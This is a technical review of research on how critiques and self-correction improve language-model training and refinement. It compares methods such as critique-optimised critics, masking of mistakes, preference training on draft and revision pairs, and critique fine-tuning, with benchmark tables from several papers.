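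A large model may not have needed a critique to find the harm in this task. The revision request already includes an instruction to remove harmful content, and the harm is easy to find in a draft that recommends an app for hacking into a neighbour's wifi. A small model might still benefit from working in two steps, but the experiment can't show whether the critique's content or the extra computation helped.

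The researchers also read samples from the 52-billion-parameter model. Some critiques were reasonable and many were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the drafts. If a critique wrongly claims that the wifi app steals credit card numbers, for example, the model still has its draft, which offered help with a break-in, and it still receives the next request, which is to remove anything dangerous or illegal. It can write a good revision from these without relying on the critique.

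An exaggerated critique may even raise the harmlessness score, because it makes the model more cautious and a preference model that measures harmlessness is unlikely to penalise extra caution. In the shoplifting example, a needless critique led only to a harmless extra plea not to commit a crime. A false critique of a summary is riskier, because the model could follow it and add a false statement to the summary.

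Bai and colleagues kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help it uncover subtler harms. Critiques plausibly help with subtler harms, since a critic is least needed for obvious ones, but Bai and colleagues didn't test this. They also observed bad critiques followed by good revisions, which weakens the transparency argument, because such a critique is a poor guide to why the revision is good.

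A later experiment with Llama models allows a similar comparison on ordinary tasks. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested dialogue, summarization, question answering, mathematics and code. GPT-4 compared each refined response with the draft and rated the refined response's quality from 1 to 10. The table shows only the cases where a model rewrote its own draft, either with no critique or with one it had written.

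| Model | Win rate, no critique | Win rate, own critique | Quality, no critique | Quality, own critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.7 | 64.2 | 5.34 | 5.63 |
| Llama 2 13B | 71.4 | 75.2 | 6.09 | 6.20 |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.2 | 71.4 | 5.59 | 5.99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2 | 71.0 | 6.08 | 6.38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.5 | 85.5 | 6.78 | 6.70 |

The two weakest models did better with their own critiques on both measures, and the strongest did slightly worse on both. For the other two, the results differed by measure. The paper gives no standard errors for these figures, and differences of a point or two could be noise, but the overall pattern resembles Anthropic's.

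Self-critiques also brought small gains in mathematics. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, had a model write eight solutions to each problem, rewrite each solution four times, and take the most common final answer. They compared a version in which the model criticised each solution before correcting it with one in which it corrected the solution directly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of their five benchmarks.

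| Model and benchmark | Eight solutions, no rewriting | Rewriting, no critique | Rewriting, own critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 79.0 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OlympiadBench | 39.5 | 44.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | 29.4 | 55.6 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, OlympiadBench | 12.5 | 23.0 | 24.5 |

Critiques raised accuracy in nine of ten comparisons, covering two models and five benchmarks, and left it unchanged in the other. This consistency makes a real effect likely, but most of the improvement came from rewriting. On MATH500, rewriting without critiques raised the smaller model's accuracy by 26.2 points, and adding critiques raised it by another 2.4. The version with critiques also generates more text, so those 2.4 points could come from extra computation rather than from identifying mistakes. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the results may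 not carry over to much stronger ones.

A critique can make the output worse. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a model criticises its plan before carrying out a task. On 100 simple database queries, the system passed 64% without the critique and 59% with it. When it could also refine its code, it passed 68% without the critique and 61% with it. The critiques raised unlikely problems, such as a filter that returns nothing, and the model introduced errors while guarding against them. With 100 queries, neither difference is conclusive, but the mechanism is plausible, because a critic that must always find a fault will eventually criticise a correct answer.

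### Training critics on the results of refinement

If a model's critiques don't help much, one response is to train it to write more useful ones. Yu and colleagues judge a critique by what happens when a model follows it. In their method, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), a critic writes four critiques of each draft. The model that wrote the draft then produces five refined outputs from each critique, and a judge model compares each of these with the draft twice, in both orders. The critique's utility is the share of comparisons that its refined outputs win, with ties counted as half:

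$$U(f)=P(x_1\succ x_0),\qquad x_1\sim\pi(\cdot\mid c,x_0,f)$$

Here $\succ$ means "is preferred to". Training moves the critic towards a distribution in which useful critiques are more probable:

$$p^*(f\mid c,x_0)\propto p(f\mid c,x_0)\exp(U(f)/\beta)$$

where $p$ is the critic before training. The loss is the squared difference between the log-probability that the critic gives to a critique and the log-probability under this target. Yu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. Suppose the critic is equally likely to write "It leaves out that she has already moved out" and "This is too vague", and their refined summaries win 90% and 50% of comparisons. In the target distribution, the first critique is $e^{(0.9-0.5)/0.1}=e^4$, or about 55, times as probable as the second.

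For comparison, the researchers used DPO to train other copies of the critics on a judge's direct preferences between critiques. The table shows how often refined outputs beat the drafts, averaged over the five kinds of task. Without any critique, the figure was 72.6.

| Critic | Untrained | Trained on preferred critiques | Trained with RCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
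| Llama 3 8B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J 13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM 13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

Three of the five untrained critics led to worse refined outputs than no critique did. Two of the three, Auto-J and UltraCM, are models built specifically to evaluate responses. Training on preferred critiques brought all five critics to roughly the level of no critique, and RCO raised all five clearly above that level.

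Three PhD students compared critiques from the RCO-trained Llama 3 8B with those of three other critics, and then compared the refined outputs. They preferred RCO's critiques by 8.5 percentage points over those of the critic trained on preferred critiques, by 31 over the untrained critic's, and by 50.5 over those of the much larger Llama 3 70B. For the refined outputs, RCO's lead was about 20 points in all three comparisons. Here too, how much the raters liked another critic's critiques barely predicted how well those critiques worked.

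According to Yu and colleagues, the critic trained on preferred critiques wrote thorough analyses but vague suggestions. In one case it advised adding citations to academic studies, and the model that followed this advice made things up. RCO's critiques were more likely to suggest specific changes the model could make. *CriticGen* (2026) trains a small model to write a score, a reason, a suggestion and then a better answer. Its results suggest that the reason matters as well as the suggestion. Removing the reasons from training lowered the refinement success rate to 60.5, and removing the suggestions lowered it to 61.6. Either change also shortens the text the model writes before the better answer, so part of the drop could come from having less computation before that answer.

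The RCO gains also appear when answers are checked for correctness instead of rated by a judge. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the drafts were correct 42.1% of the time. Rewriting them without a critique raised this to 54.4%. Rewriting them with critiques from Llama 3 8B raised it to 58.1% before RCO training and 71.0% after. *Critique-RL* (2025) also reports that critics trained with reinforcement learning help more than ordinary self-refinement on these problems.

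It is harder to tell what the trained critics added, because RCO rewards any critique that leads to a better output, including one that solves the problem itself. The gains in mathematics may therefore partly reflect new information. An untrained Llama 3 70B critic did better still, at 76.1%, and was probably better at mathematics than most of the models whose outputs it critiqued. Ji and colleagues' trained critic may have had a similar advantage.

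*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) compared two sources of training critiques. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, 23.3% of first answers were correct. After one round of correction, accuracy rose to 33.3% with a critic trained on its own critiques and 40.0% with one trained on critiques from the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The test had only 30 problems, so the gap between the two critics is two problems.

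In another of Yu and colleagues' results, Llama 3 70B's rewrites beat its original drafts 87.5% of the time when it had no critique. Critiques from Llama 2 7B before RCO training lowered this to 81.5%, while critiques from the RCO-trained version raised it to 92.1%. New information can't easily explain the improvement, because the smaller critic is unlikely to have known much that the larger model didn't. The critic was probably pointing to faults that the larger model could fix, or steering it towards the kind of answer that judges prefer. Extra computation by the larger model is a weaker explanation here than in self-critique, because the larger model didn't write a critique before rewriting.

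### When the right answer is already visible

A critique adds less when the model can compare a wrong answer with a corrected one. Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues tested this in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (2025) by putting eight worked maths problems in a model's prompt. In one problem, a box holds four bags of cookies. The wrong answer divides the calories per bag by four, while the right answer multiplies them by four.

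The researchers compared prompts that contained only right answers, prompts that paired wrong answers with right ones, and prompts that also explained each mistake. Seven models then had to solve new problems, judge answers, or correct wrong answers to problems from four datasets. The last task is a form of refinement. Average accuracy on that task was 2.2 points higher with the pairs alone than with pairs and explanations, and 4.4 points higher than with only right answers. For example, WizardLM corrected 82.3% of wrong answers on GSM8K after seeing only the pairs, 78.5% when it also saw explanations, and 72.4% after seeing only right answers.

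Prompt length doesn't explain why the prompts with pairs did better. When the researchers added six more problems to the prompts with only right answers, to make them about as long as the prompts with pairs, those with pairs still did better in over 80% of cases. The prompts with explanations were the longest, and they also did worse than the prompts with pairs.

The models also seemed able to infer the explanations from the pairs. When the models wrote explanations for new answers, annotators rated them on a scale from 0 to 2. Models that had seen only the pairs averaged 0.98, nearly the same as the 1.01 for models that had also seen explanations, while models that had seen only right answers averaged 0.68. A right answer beside a wrong one already shows where the mistake is and how to fix it, so an explanation may add little.

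These explanations were about the examples in the prompt, not the wrong answer the model had to correct, so the experiment doesn't show that a critique of a model's own draft is useless. Unlike those examples, a new draft has no corrected version beside it. But a developer preparing training data has both the draft and the refined output, which is much closer to what these prompts contained. Alazraki and colleagues leave to future work whether explanations are just as unnecessary in fine-tuning.

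## Keeping the draft and the critique in the training data

ILF discards the draft and the critique before training, but Scheurer and colleagues also tried keeping them. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the same 5,000 examples. The input was the post and the draft, and the target was the critique followed by the refined summary. They hoped the model would improve a draft more if it first wrote down the draft's faults, much as models often reason better when they write out intermediate steps.

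The model trained with the draft and the critique kept in the data won 26.1% ± 1.7 of comparisons with the annotators' summaries, compared with 36.0% ± 1.8 for the model trained on refined summaries alone. The gap of 9.9 points is about four standard errors, so it is much better established than the other differences between training targets in the summary experiments.

The loss was $-\log p(f,x_1\mid c,x_0)$, plus the usual small term for the prompt. Since the draft is part of the prompt, each of its tokens apparently had a tenth of the full weight. Critiques averaged 20 tokens and refined summaries had at most 48, so roughly 30% or more of the fully weighted tokens were in critiques.

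The two models also had different tasks at test time. The ordinary ILF model wrote a summary from the post, while the combined model received a draft from FeedME, critiqued it, and wrote a new summary. Its result therefore depended largely on the drafts, which were weak. FeedME's summaries had won 22.5% of comparisons in the first evaluation, and would probably have won 27% to 29% in the second, where summaries unchanged from the first won more often. On that estimate, the combined model's critiques and rewrites didn't improve the drafts, although FeedME had improved its own drafts when the researchers simply told it to improve them.

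Scheurer and colleagues blame the difficulty of generating both texts, and suspect that a better model, more data or different training settings would help. They had reused settings chosen for writing summaries directly from posts, a task with a shorter target and no draft to read. Training also differed from use, because the model learned to write the refined summary after reading a person's critique but had to rely on its own critique at test time. A mistake in that critique could then carry over into the summary.

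So the experiment is good evidence that 5,000 examples didn't turn GPT-3 into a useful critic and editor of summaries, but only weak evidence that including critiques in the training loss makes a model worse at summarising. The researchers never had the combined model summarise a post without a draft. A better test would train one model on ILF's usual data and another on the same data plus critique examples, then give both only the post. Later work on mathematics comes close to this design.

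### Criticism and correction as separate tasks

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had already split criticism and correction into separate training examples. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, they trained OpenAI models to summarise a particular aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, a model described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The refined answer placed the kingdom in Minecraft.

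The same model learned to write the draft, the critique and the refined answer, each in a separate training example. The researchers masked everything except the target text, which a person had supplied. In a critique example, the input was the story and the draft, and the loss covered only the critique. In a refinement example, the input also included the critique, and the loss covered only the refined answer.

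The critique and refinement losses together equal the loss in Scheurer and colleagues' combined run. The added task of answering from scratch lets one model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it.

The larger models could improve their own summaries this way, but the smallest ones could not. Refinement with a critique also beat refinement without one when the researchers sampled several critiques and kept a good one. GPT-3's critiques in the combined run were not selected this way, which may be another reason they helped so little.

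In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, An, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested whether practice at correction also improves a model's first answers to mathematics and common-sense questions. They collected wrong solutions from several language models and had GPT-4 correct them. Each training example had a question and a wrong solution as input. The target was the step containing the mistake, an explanation of the mistake, and a correct solution from that step onwards.

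In one of their examples, a man spends $2,000 making a film and sells 50,000 copies at a profit of $9 each. The wrong solution gives a profit of $450,000. The error, according to the correction, is that step 4 ignores the cost of making the film, and the corrected profit is $448,000.

The researchers kept a correction only if its final answer was right. Of 50 corrections they checked by hand, 35 were excellent, 11 were good but somewhat discontinuous with the original solution, and 4 were poor. They then mixed the corrections with ordinary worked solutions and fine-tuned five models. At test time the models solved new problems without a draft or critique, so any benefit from the corrections had to come from transfer.

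Adding corrections improved accuracy slightly in all 25 combinations of five models and five benchmarks, by 0.3 to 4.6 points and 1.7 on average. Some of this gain came from having more training text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

| Model | Solutions only | Solutions only, with as many tokens as the last column | Solutions and corrections |
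|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.9 | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 81.4 | 82.1 | 83.5 |

Extra text accounts for between a third and a half of these two gains. The remaining 1.4 or 1.5 points are about as large as the sampling error on 1,319 test problems. The researchers also tested each model at up to 20 checkpoints and reported its best score, which inflates every score in the table. The individual gains are uncertain, but a training method with no effect would be unlikely to score higher in all 25 comparisons, even though some of the benchmarks share training data.

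Another comparison by An and colleagues bears more directly on whether to keep the critique. They extracted the corrected solution from each correction and added it to the training data as an ordinary solution. This is roughly ILF, because the model trains on the question and the corrected output but not the mistake or the explanation. Training on the full corrections gave better results for four of the five models.

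This supports keeping some of the material that ILF discards, though it doesn't identify which part. Unlike the extracted solutions, the full corrections include the wrong solution, the location of the mistake and the explanation. Alazraki and colleagues had found that models could learn from wrong and right answers side by side in a prompt without any explanation. If the same is true here, the benefit would come from the draft, and the critique could be left out.

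### Mistakes in the middle of a solution

An and colleagues could easily keep wrong solutions out of the target because each one came before its correction. Masking a mistake is harder when it is made and corrected partway through a single solution. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied such solutions in *Physics of Language Models*, using artificial maths problems where they could control every mistake.

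A program generated the problems, whose answers are quantities such as the number of backpacks in a school. Each step of a solution defines one quantity and computes it from earlier ones. The models' most common error was to start on a quantity before they had everything needed to compute it. The researchers inserted errors of this kind into correct solutions. After each error they added a one-token critique, a marker meaning "go back", and then another attempt at the step.

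They trained models from scratch on these solutions, sometimes leaving the mistaken words out of the loss. The loss always included the marker and the correction. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more mistakes in their data trained on fewer problems. The table gives average accuracy across the test sets.

| Chance of inserting a mistake at each step | Mistakes in the loss | Mistakes masked |
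|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.8 | – |
| 5% | 93.3 | 93.1 |
| 10% | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| 20% | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| 50% | 97.5 | 97.7 |

Solutions with many mistakes were better training data than perfect ones, and masking the mistakes made almost no difference to average accuracy. Neither masking the mistakes nor leaving them unmasked was consistently better. On the hardest problems in the easier of the two datasets, masking lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points at mistake rates from 5% to 20% when the question came after the facts, and raised it by 2 to 4 points when the question came first.

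Masking had a clearer effect on how often the models made mistakes. With a mistake rate of 20% in the training data, even the model trained without masking went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem. At 50%, it went back two to four times, and masking reduced that number. So the models learned to make mistakes when the training data contained enough of them, but they also learned to retract them.

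The model rarely made errors when the rate of mistakes in the training data was moderate, partly because the researchers chose the mistakes at random. Suppose a step has two correct continuations and eight wrong ones, and half of the training examples contain a mistake at that step. The model learns to give each correct continuation a probability of about 25% and each wrong one about 6%. At a low sampling temperature, which favours the most probable continuations, it will nearly always choose a correct one.

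Real drafts don't have this protection, because a model already assigns high probability to its own mistakes. In the running example, "Should I leave him?" might be the most likely ending for a summary of the post, and training on drafts that end this way would make it even more likely. The finding that masking is unnecessary may therefore not apply to drafts that a model wrote itself.

Another experiment in the paper is relevant to the choice between critiques and corrections. Ye and colleagues showed that a model trained only on correct solutions could already detect errors quite well. With very little extra training, it could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute, although it caught only about 60% of its own errors. Making the model retry a step whenever it detected a mistake raised accuracy on one set of hard problems from 78% to 80%. Training on mistakes and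 corrections from the start raised it to 95%.

Detecting a wrong step was therefore much less useful than having practised what to write next. But critiques of these problems could contain little more than "not yet". A critique that explains how to fix an error also contains part of the correction.

The mistakes didn't have to be realistic. The researchers also took correct solutions, copied a random later step to an earlier position and treated it as an error. This worked nearly as well as using carefully constructed mistakes. Perhaps the models were learning a general habit of checking whether they are ready to take a step, which doesn't depend on seeing their own errors.

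All of these gains came from including mistakes in the original training. When the researchers started with a model trained on perfect solutions and applied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts relatively few parameters, the model didn't learn to correct itself. With the smallest adjustments, it did worse than before. Fine-tuning every parameter worked, but it took as much data as the original training.

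That would be a problem for training on critiques, which almost always happens in fine-tuning. But An and colleagues got their gains by fine-tuning with a version of LoRA. Their goal was easier, because their models only had to solve problems, not correct themselves along the way. The Llama models had also learned from ordinary text, which contains at least some arguments and corrections, while the models in the artificial experiment had been trained only on data without mistakes.

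### Whether a model learns the flaw

A natural worry about keeping drafts is that the model will learn to write them. It might seem that a critique after the draft would prevent this by marking the draft as bad, but the loss doesn't work that way. If every token carries loss, the loss for a whole example splits into three parts:

$$-\log p(x_0\mid c)-\log p(f\mid c,x_0)-\log p(x_1\mid c,x_0,f)$$

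The first part is the same as the loss for fine-tuning on the draft as if it were a good summary. The model writes from left to right, so later text can't affect this term. If "It leaves out that she has already moved out" follows the draft in the training text, the model learns to write that criticism after such a draft, but it still learns to write the draft. A warning could change this only if it came before the draft. If the heading "A poor summary:" came first, the model would learn to write such drafts after that heading, and a developer could leave the heading out when using the model.

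How much harm the first term does depends on where the drafts come from. If a model trains on a large, unfiltered sample of its own drafts, the effects cancel on average:

$$\sum_{x_0}\pi_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_0\mid c)=\nabla_\theta\sum_{x_0}\pi_\theta(x_0\mid c)=0$$

Here $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which training would move the model's parameters. The total is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the model can't raise all of them at once. Suppose a model leaves out the move in 60% of its summaries. Training it on everything it writes doesn't systematically push it away from 60%. But training it only on the drafts that a critic found fault with pushes it towards leaving out the move every time.

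Drafts in critique data are often chosen because they failed. In the code version of ILF, people criticised only failed programs, and An and colleagues deliberately used only wrong solutions as drafts. Masking matters most for data like these. Drafts from a stronger model, however, can be useful to train on. GPT-3 became better at summarising when it trained on FeedME's uncorrected summaries.

Flawed targets also do less damage than one might expect. *Shape of Thought* (2025) fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on solutions to maths problems, replacing varying shares of them with completely flawed ones from a larger Gemma model. Accuracy fell steadily once more than a quarter of the solutions were flawed, but by at most 0.09 (presumably nine percentage points) even when all of them were. With a quarter flawed, the model still did better than one trained on human-written solutions.

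The paper's explanation is that the generated solutions were closer to what the model would already write. Before training, the model's loss was between 0.55 and 0.59 on the generated solutions, flawed or not, and 0.86 on the human ones. This resembles the difference between refined and human summaries in the ILF experiments. It also suggests that much of what a model learns from a worked solution is how to lay one out, which it can learn from a flawed solution too. Still, accuracy did fall, and a developer who has the corrected solution has no reason to accept lower accuracy.

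Recent methods usually mask the mistakes from the loss. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), a wrong first answer stays in the context, but the loss covers only the critique and the revision. When the first answer is right, the training text ends after the critique, so the model also learns to stop there. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) omits the critique. It cuts off a flawed solution partway and computes the loss only on a continuation that recovers from the error, so the model has to detect the error but isn't trained to describe it.

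*Teaching LLMs String Matching, Backtracking, and Error Recovery* (2026) makes the opposite choice for bit-manipulation puzzles. It computes loss on the model's guesses, including wrong ones, and on its recoveries, but masks the feedback, which a program produces by checking each guess against 64 rows of hidden data. The feedback is masked because predicting it would require the model to do the checking itself.

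These choices make sense given which texts the model will have to write when people use it. A program's feedback can stay masked if the program will still be available to provide it. Otherwise, the model has to write the feedback itself, which it was never trained to do. A model that criticises its own answers needs loss on the critique for the same reason. The draft rarely needs loss, because a developer can teach the model to write first answers from good examples. Ye and colleagues found that masking mistakes did not reduce accuracy, so masking the draft seems the safer default.

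### Training a model to check its own answers

The combined run failed with GPT-3, but a similar loss worked much better two years later. *Double-Checker* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started from two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had learned to write long chains of reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1. These models often reconsidered their reasoning as they worked but were poor at criticising a finished answer. When the researchers asked for a critique, the smaller model never wrote an informative one and the larger did so 8.5% of the time.

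Models stronger than the one being trained produced the data. One model answered a maths question, and a critic that had been told whether the answer was right wrote an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. If the answer was wrong, a model used the critique to solve the problem again, and the researchers kept the example only if the new answer was correct. The model being trained was given the question and a summary of the first attempt, and the loss was computed on the critique, the new reasoning and the new answer. The researchers also added ordinary questions with worked solutions, which brought the total to only 1,730 examples.

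After training, the model answers a question, criticises its answer and tries again until it judges the answer correct or runs out of rounds. Xu and colleagues compared this model with one fine-tuned on the same questions without critiques. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 2024 AIME and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| | AIME, 7B | GPQA, 7B | AIME, 32B |
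|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 56.7 | 20.7 | 72.1 |
| Fine-tuned without critiques | 57.1 | 24.2 | 74.6 |
| Fine-tuned with critiques, first answer | 57.3 | 33.3 | 77.7 |
| The same model after one round of criticism | 62.7 | 43.4 | 79.8 |
| The same model after three rounds | 66.4 | 44.4 | – |

The third row is the most useful for deciding whether to include critiques in the loss, because it measures answers written without criticism at test time. Training with critiques made almost no difference to the smaller model's first answers on AIME. It raised the larger model's accuracy by 3.1 points, or about one problem out of 30.

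The 9-point gain on GPQA is larger but hard to interpret. Each question has four options, so guessing should score about 25%. The smaller model scored less than that both before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning without critiques, probably because many of its answers were unfinished or in the wrong format. The model trained with critiques wrote shorter first answers, so it may simply have finished more of them.

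Most of the smaller model's gain on AIME came from criticising and revising its answers at test time, which takes more computation. It wrote about 13,500 tokens for its first answer and 24,900 by the end of three rounds, so some of the improvement could come from the extra attempts. But the untrained model gained only about two points when the researchers made it try again, which suggests that training on critiques made the further attempts more productive.

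Averaged over five benchmarks, the smaller model scored 61.9% with critiques in its training data and 53.9% without. For the larger model, the scores were 75.4% and 71.6%. The paper's abstract exaggerates somewhat by reporting that performance on AIME rose "from 4.4% to 18.2%". These numbers can't be accuracies, and if they are a range of gains, the upper figure is too high, since the AIME gains in the paper's results run from 4.4 to 14.2 points.

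The smaller model needed the ordinary worked solutions. Without them, its average fell from 61.9% to 52.8%, slightly below the score for training without critiques. Xu and colleagues think the model lost its ability to answer questions directly. That can't explain why the combined summary model failed, since it never had to write its own drafts. But replacing refined outputs with critique-and-refinement examples could make a model worse at answering questions, because it would be trained only to repair answers.

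Several differences likely explain why this experiment succeeded and the one on summaries failed. The critic knew which answers were right, every corrected answer passed a check, and the model could reason at length between the critique and the new answer. The starting models were also far more capable than GPT-3. The experiment doesn't separate these factors, but its success shows that putting critiques in the loss doesn't always lead to poor results like those with summaries.

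### The draft as the rejected answer

Masking stops a model from learning to write the draft, but it doesn't teach the model to avoid it. DPO can do that, with the refined output as the better answer in each pair and the draft as the worse one. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_1\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_1\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_0\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)}\right)$$

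where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the model from before training and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly a given change in probabilities affects the loss. At the start the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. It falls as the refined output gains on the draft. The critique again has no place in the loss and serves only to produce the better half of the pair.

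Unlike fine-tuning on the refined output, this loss can concentrate on the correction. Suppose the refinement model makes a small edit to the draft summary, giving "My boyfriend and I keep fighting about money. I moved out. Should I go back?" The first sentence is the same in both versions, so its tokens have the same probabilities in each and cancel when the loss subtracts one log probability from the other. Only the words after that sentence affect training. In ordinary fine-tuning, the shared sentence would make up more than half of the words in the target.

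The cancellation is exact only up to the first difference. The original refined summary, "I moved out after a year of fights…", begins differently from the draft, so none of its terms cancel exactly and the correction is mixed with changes of wording. Pairs should therefore be most informative when the reviser changes as little as possible. The human repairs of Python programs changed little, and they made better fine-tuning targets than independently written solutions, even without the failed programs as rejected answers.

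Unlike ILF's loss, DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two outputs' log-probabilities, so the refined summary can become less probable during training as long as the draft's probability falls further. For example, if the log-probability of the refined summary drops by 2 and that of the draft by 10, then at $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37, even though the model is now about seven times less likely to write the refined summary. Adding ILF's loss for the refined summary counteracts this.

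The model will also learn any other difference that regularly separates refined outputs from drafts. If refined summaries tend to be longer than drafts, for example, DPO will train the model to write longer summaries. A critique can't prevent this, because the training data doesn't indicate which difference the critic cared about.

The available results are mixed. Ji and colleagues' pairs worked better than ordinary human preferences, but this may be because their refined responses were better than the ones people had chosen from. In Hugging Face's small test, DPO on drafts and revisions did not improve on fine-tuning on the revisions alone.

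Preference training can also prepare a model to correct itself. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) first trains a model to prefer correct steps over wrong ones within a solution. The model then learns to write solutions in which a mistaken step can be followed by a step that reports the error and then by a corrected step. Using both stages makes sense because the model still needs to correct the mistakes that preference training doesn't prevent.

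## Training on the critique alone

Critique fine-tuning trains a model to write critiques of given answers and then tests whether it has become better at answering. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, reported that for mathematics this worked better than training on answers. Ordinary imitation and critique fine-tuning use these two losses:

$$-\log p(x\mid c)\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\log p(f\mid c,x_0)$$

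Here $c$ is a question, $x$ is an answer to imitate, $x_0$ is an answer that may be wrong, and $f$ is a critique of $x_0$. At test time the model receives only $c$.

Earlier work had used this loss to train models to criticise. Saunders and colleagues taught a model criticism alongside other tasks, and *RL4F* (2023) trained a small critic while GPT-3 did the answering and refining.

### Fifty thousand critiques

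The questions came from WebInstruct, a collection from educational and quiz websites that is about two-thirds mathematical. Language models had extracted and rewritten the answers, and nobody had checked them. Wang and colleagues say that more than half were wrong, though GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct.

GPT-4o wrote all the critiques. Its instructions were to explain briefly whether a student's answer was correct and end with a verdict. In one example, a student lists what mitosis does for living things and includes producing eggs and sperm. The critique explains that eggs and sperm come from meiosis, confirms that the rest of the list is correct, and concludes that the answer is wrong.

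The researchers compared 50,000 such critiques with three sets of 50,000 answers. One set contained original WebInstruct answers, another contained original answers that GPT-4o had judged correct, and the last contained GPT-4o's own answers. They fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models that had not been instruction-tuned. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training target | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
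|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Answers GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Training on critiques beat training on the best set of answers by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points. The averages give equal weight to two very small tests, one with only 30 questions, but training on critiques also led by 6 to 10 points on the much larger MATH benchmark.

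This lead is partly due to the poor results of imitation. Training on the original answers made all three models worse, and even GPT-4o's answers slightly lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score. But critique fine-tuning also raised scores by 7 to 19 points over the untrained models.

The experiment doesn't compare training on critiques with training on corrected versions of the same student answers, which is the comparison that matters most for ILF. GPT-4o wrote its answers without seeing the students' attempts. In the Python experiments, repaired programs were much better targets than independently written ones, so corrections might have closed some or all of the gap with critiques. The evidence therefore supports the paper's subtitle, which claims that learning to critique is more effective than learning to imitate, only for imitation of answers written independently of the students' attempts.

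Critique fine-tuning also took little compute. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.2% on five benchmarks after 8 GPU-hours of training. Two versions of SimpleRL, an open project that trained the same model with reinforcement learning, reached 48.9% and 50.9% after 1,152 GPU-hours. But the 8 GPU-hours don't include the compute GPT-4o used to write 50,000 critiques.

### Changing the answers, the critic and the length

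Wang and colleagues varied the recipe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in several ways.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's critiques of WebInstruct answers | 57.1 |
| GPT-4o's critiques of the model's own answers | 55.1 |
| Only critiques about as long as ordinary answers | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini's critiques of WebInstruct answers | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o's critiques mixed with 50,000 good solutions | 54.8 |
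| GPT-4o's critiques first, then the good solutions | 51.6 |
| The good solutions alone | 49.7 |

Training on GPT-4o's critiques of other models' answers worked slightly better than training on its critiques of the model's own answers. The choice of critic had a larger effect; scores fell 5.1 points when the weaker GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques.

The critiques didn't have to be perfect. The researchers read 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found errors in about 20% of them, such as approving a wrong step or rejecting a right one. In one critique, GPT-4o approved incorrect roots of a quadratic equation.

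The advantage over imitation depended heavily on the quality of the original answers. With WebInstruct, training on critiques scored 22 points higher than training on the original answers. With NuminaMath, which has better solutions, the gap was smaller, at 53.2% to 47.3%.

Training on both critiques and good solutions gave lower accuracy than training on critiques alone, and the researchers suggest that the two objectives conflict. But the solutions came from a separate dataset, AceMath, so they weren't corrections of the answers that GPT-4o had criticised. Compared with training on the AceMath solutions alone, adding critiques raised accuracy from 49.7% to 54.8%, although it also doubled the amount of data.

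The researchers then asked the trained model to criticise its own answers at test time. In one version, it solved the problem, criticised its solution and corrected it in a single response. In the other, it criticised each answer separately and started again if it found a mistake, with up to eight attempts. At a low sampling temperature, accuracy on MATH was 78.8% for direct answers, 77.2% for the single response and 77.9% for repeated attempts. Self-criticism was ahead only on Minerva-Math at a higher temperature, and only slightly.

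The model could approve wrong answers and reject correct ones. On a question about how many ways there are to pair one of four bowls with one of four glasses, it approved an answer of 1 on one occasion and rejected the correct answer of 16 on another.

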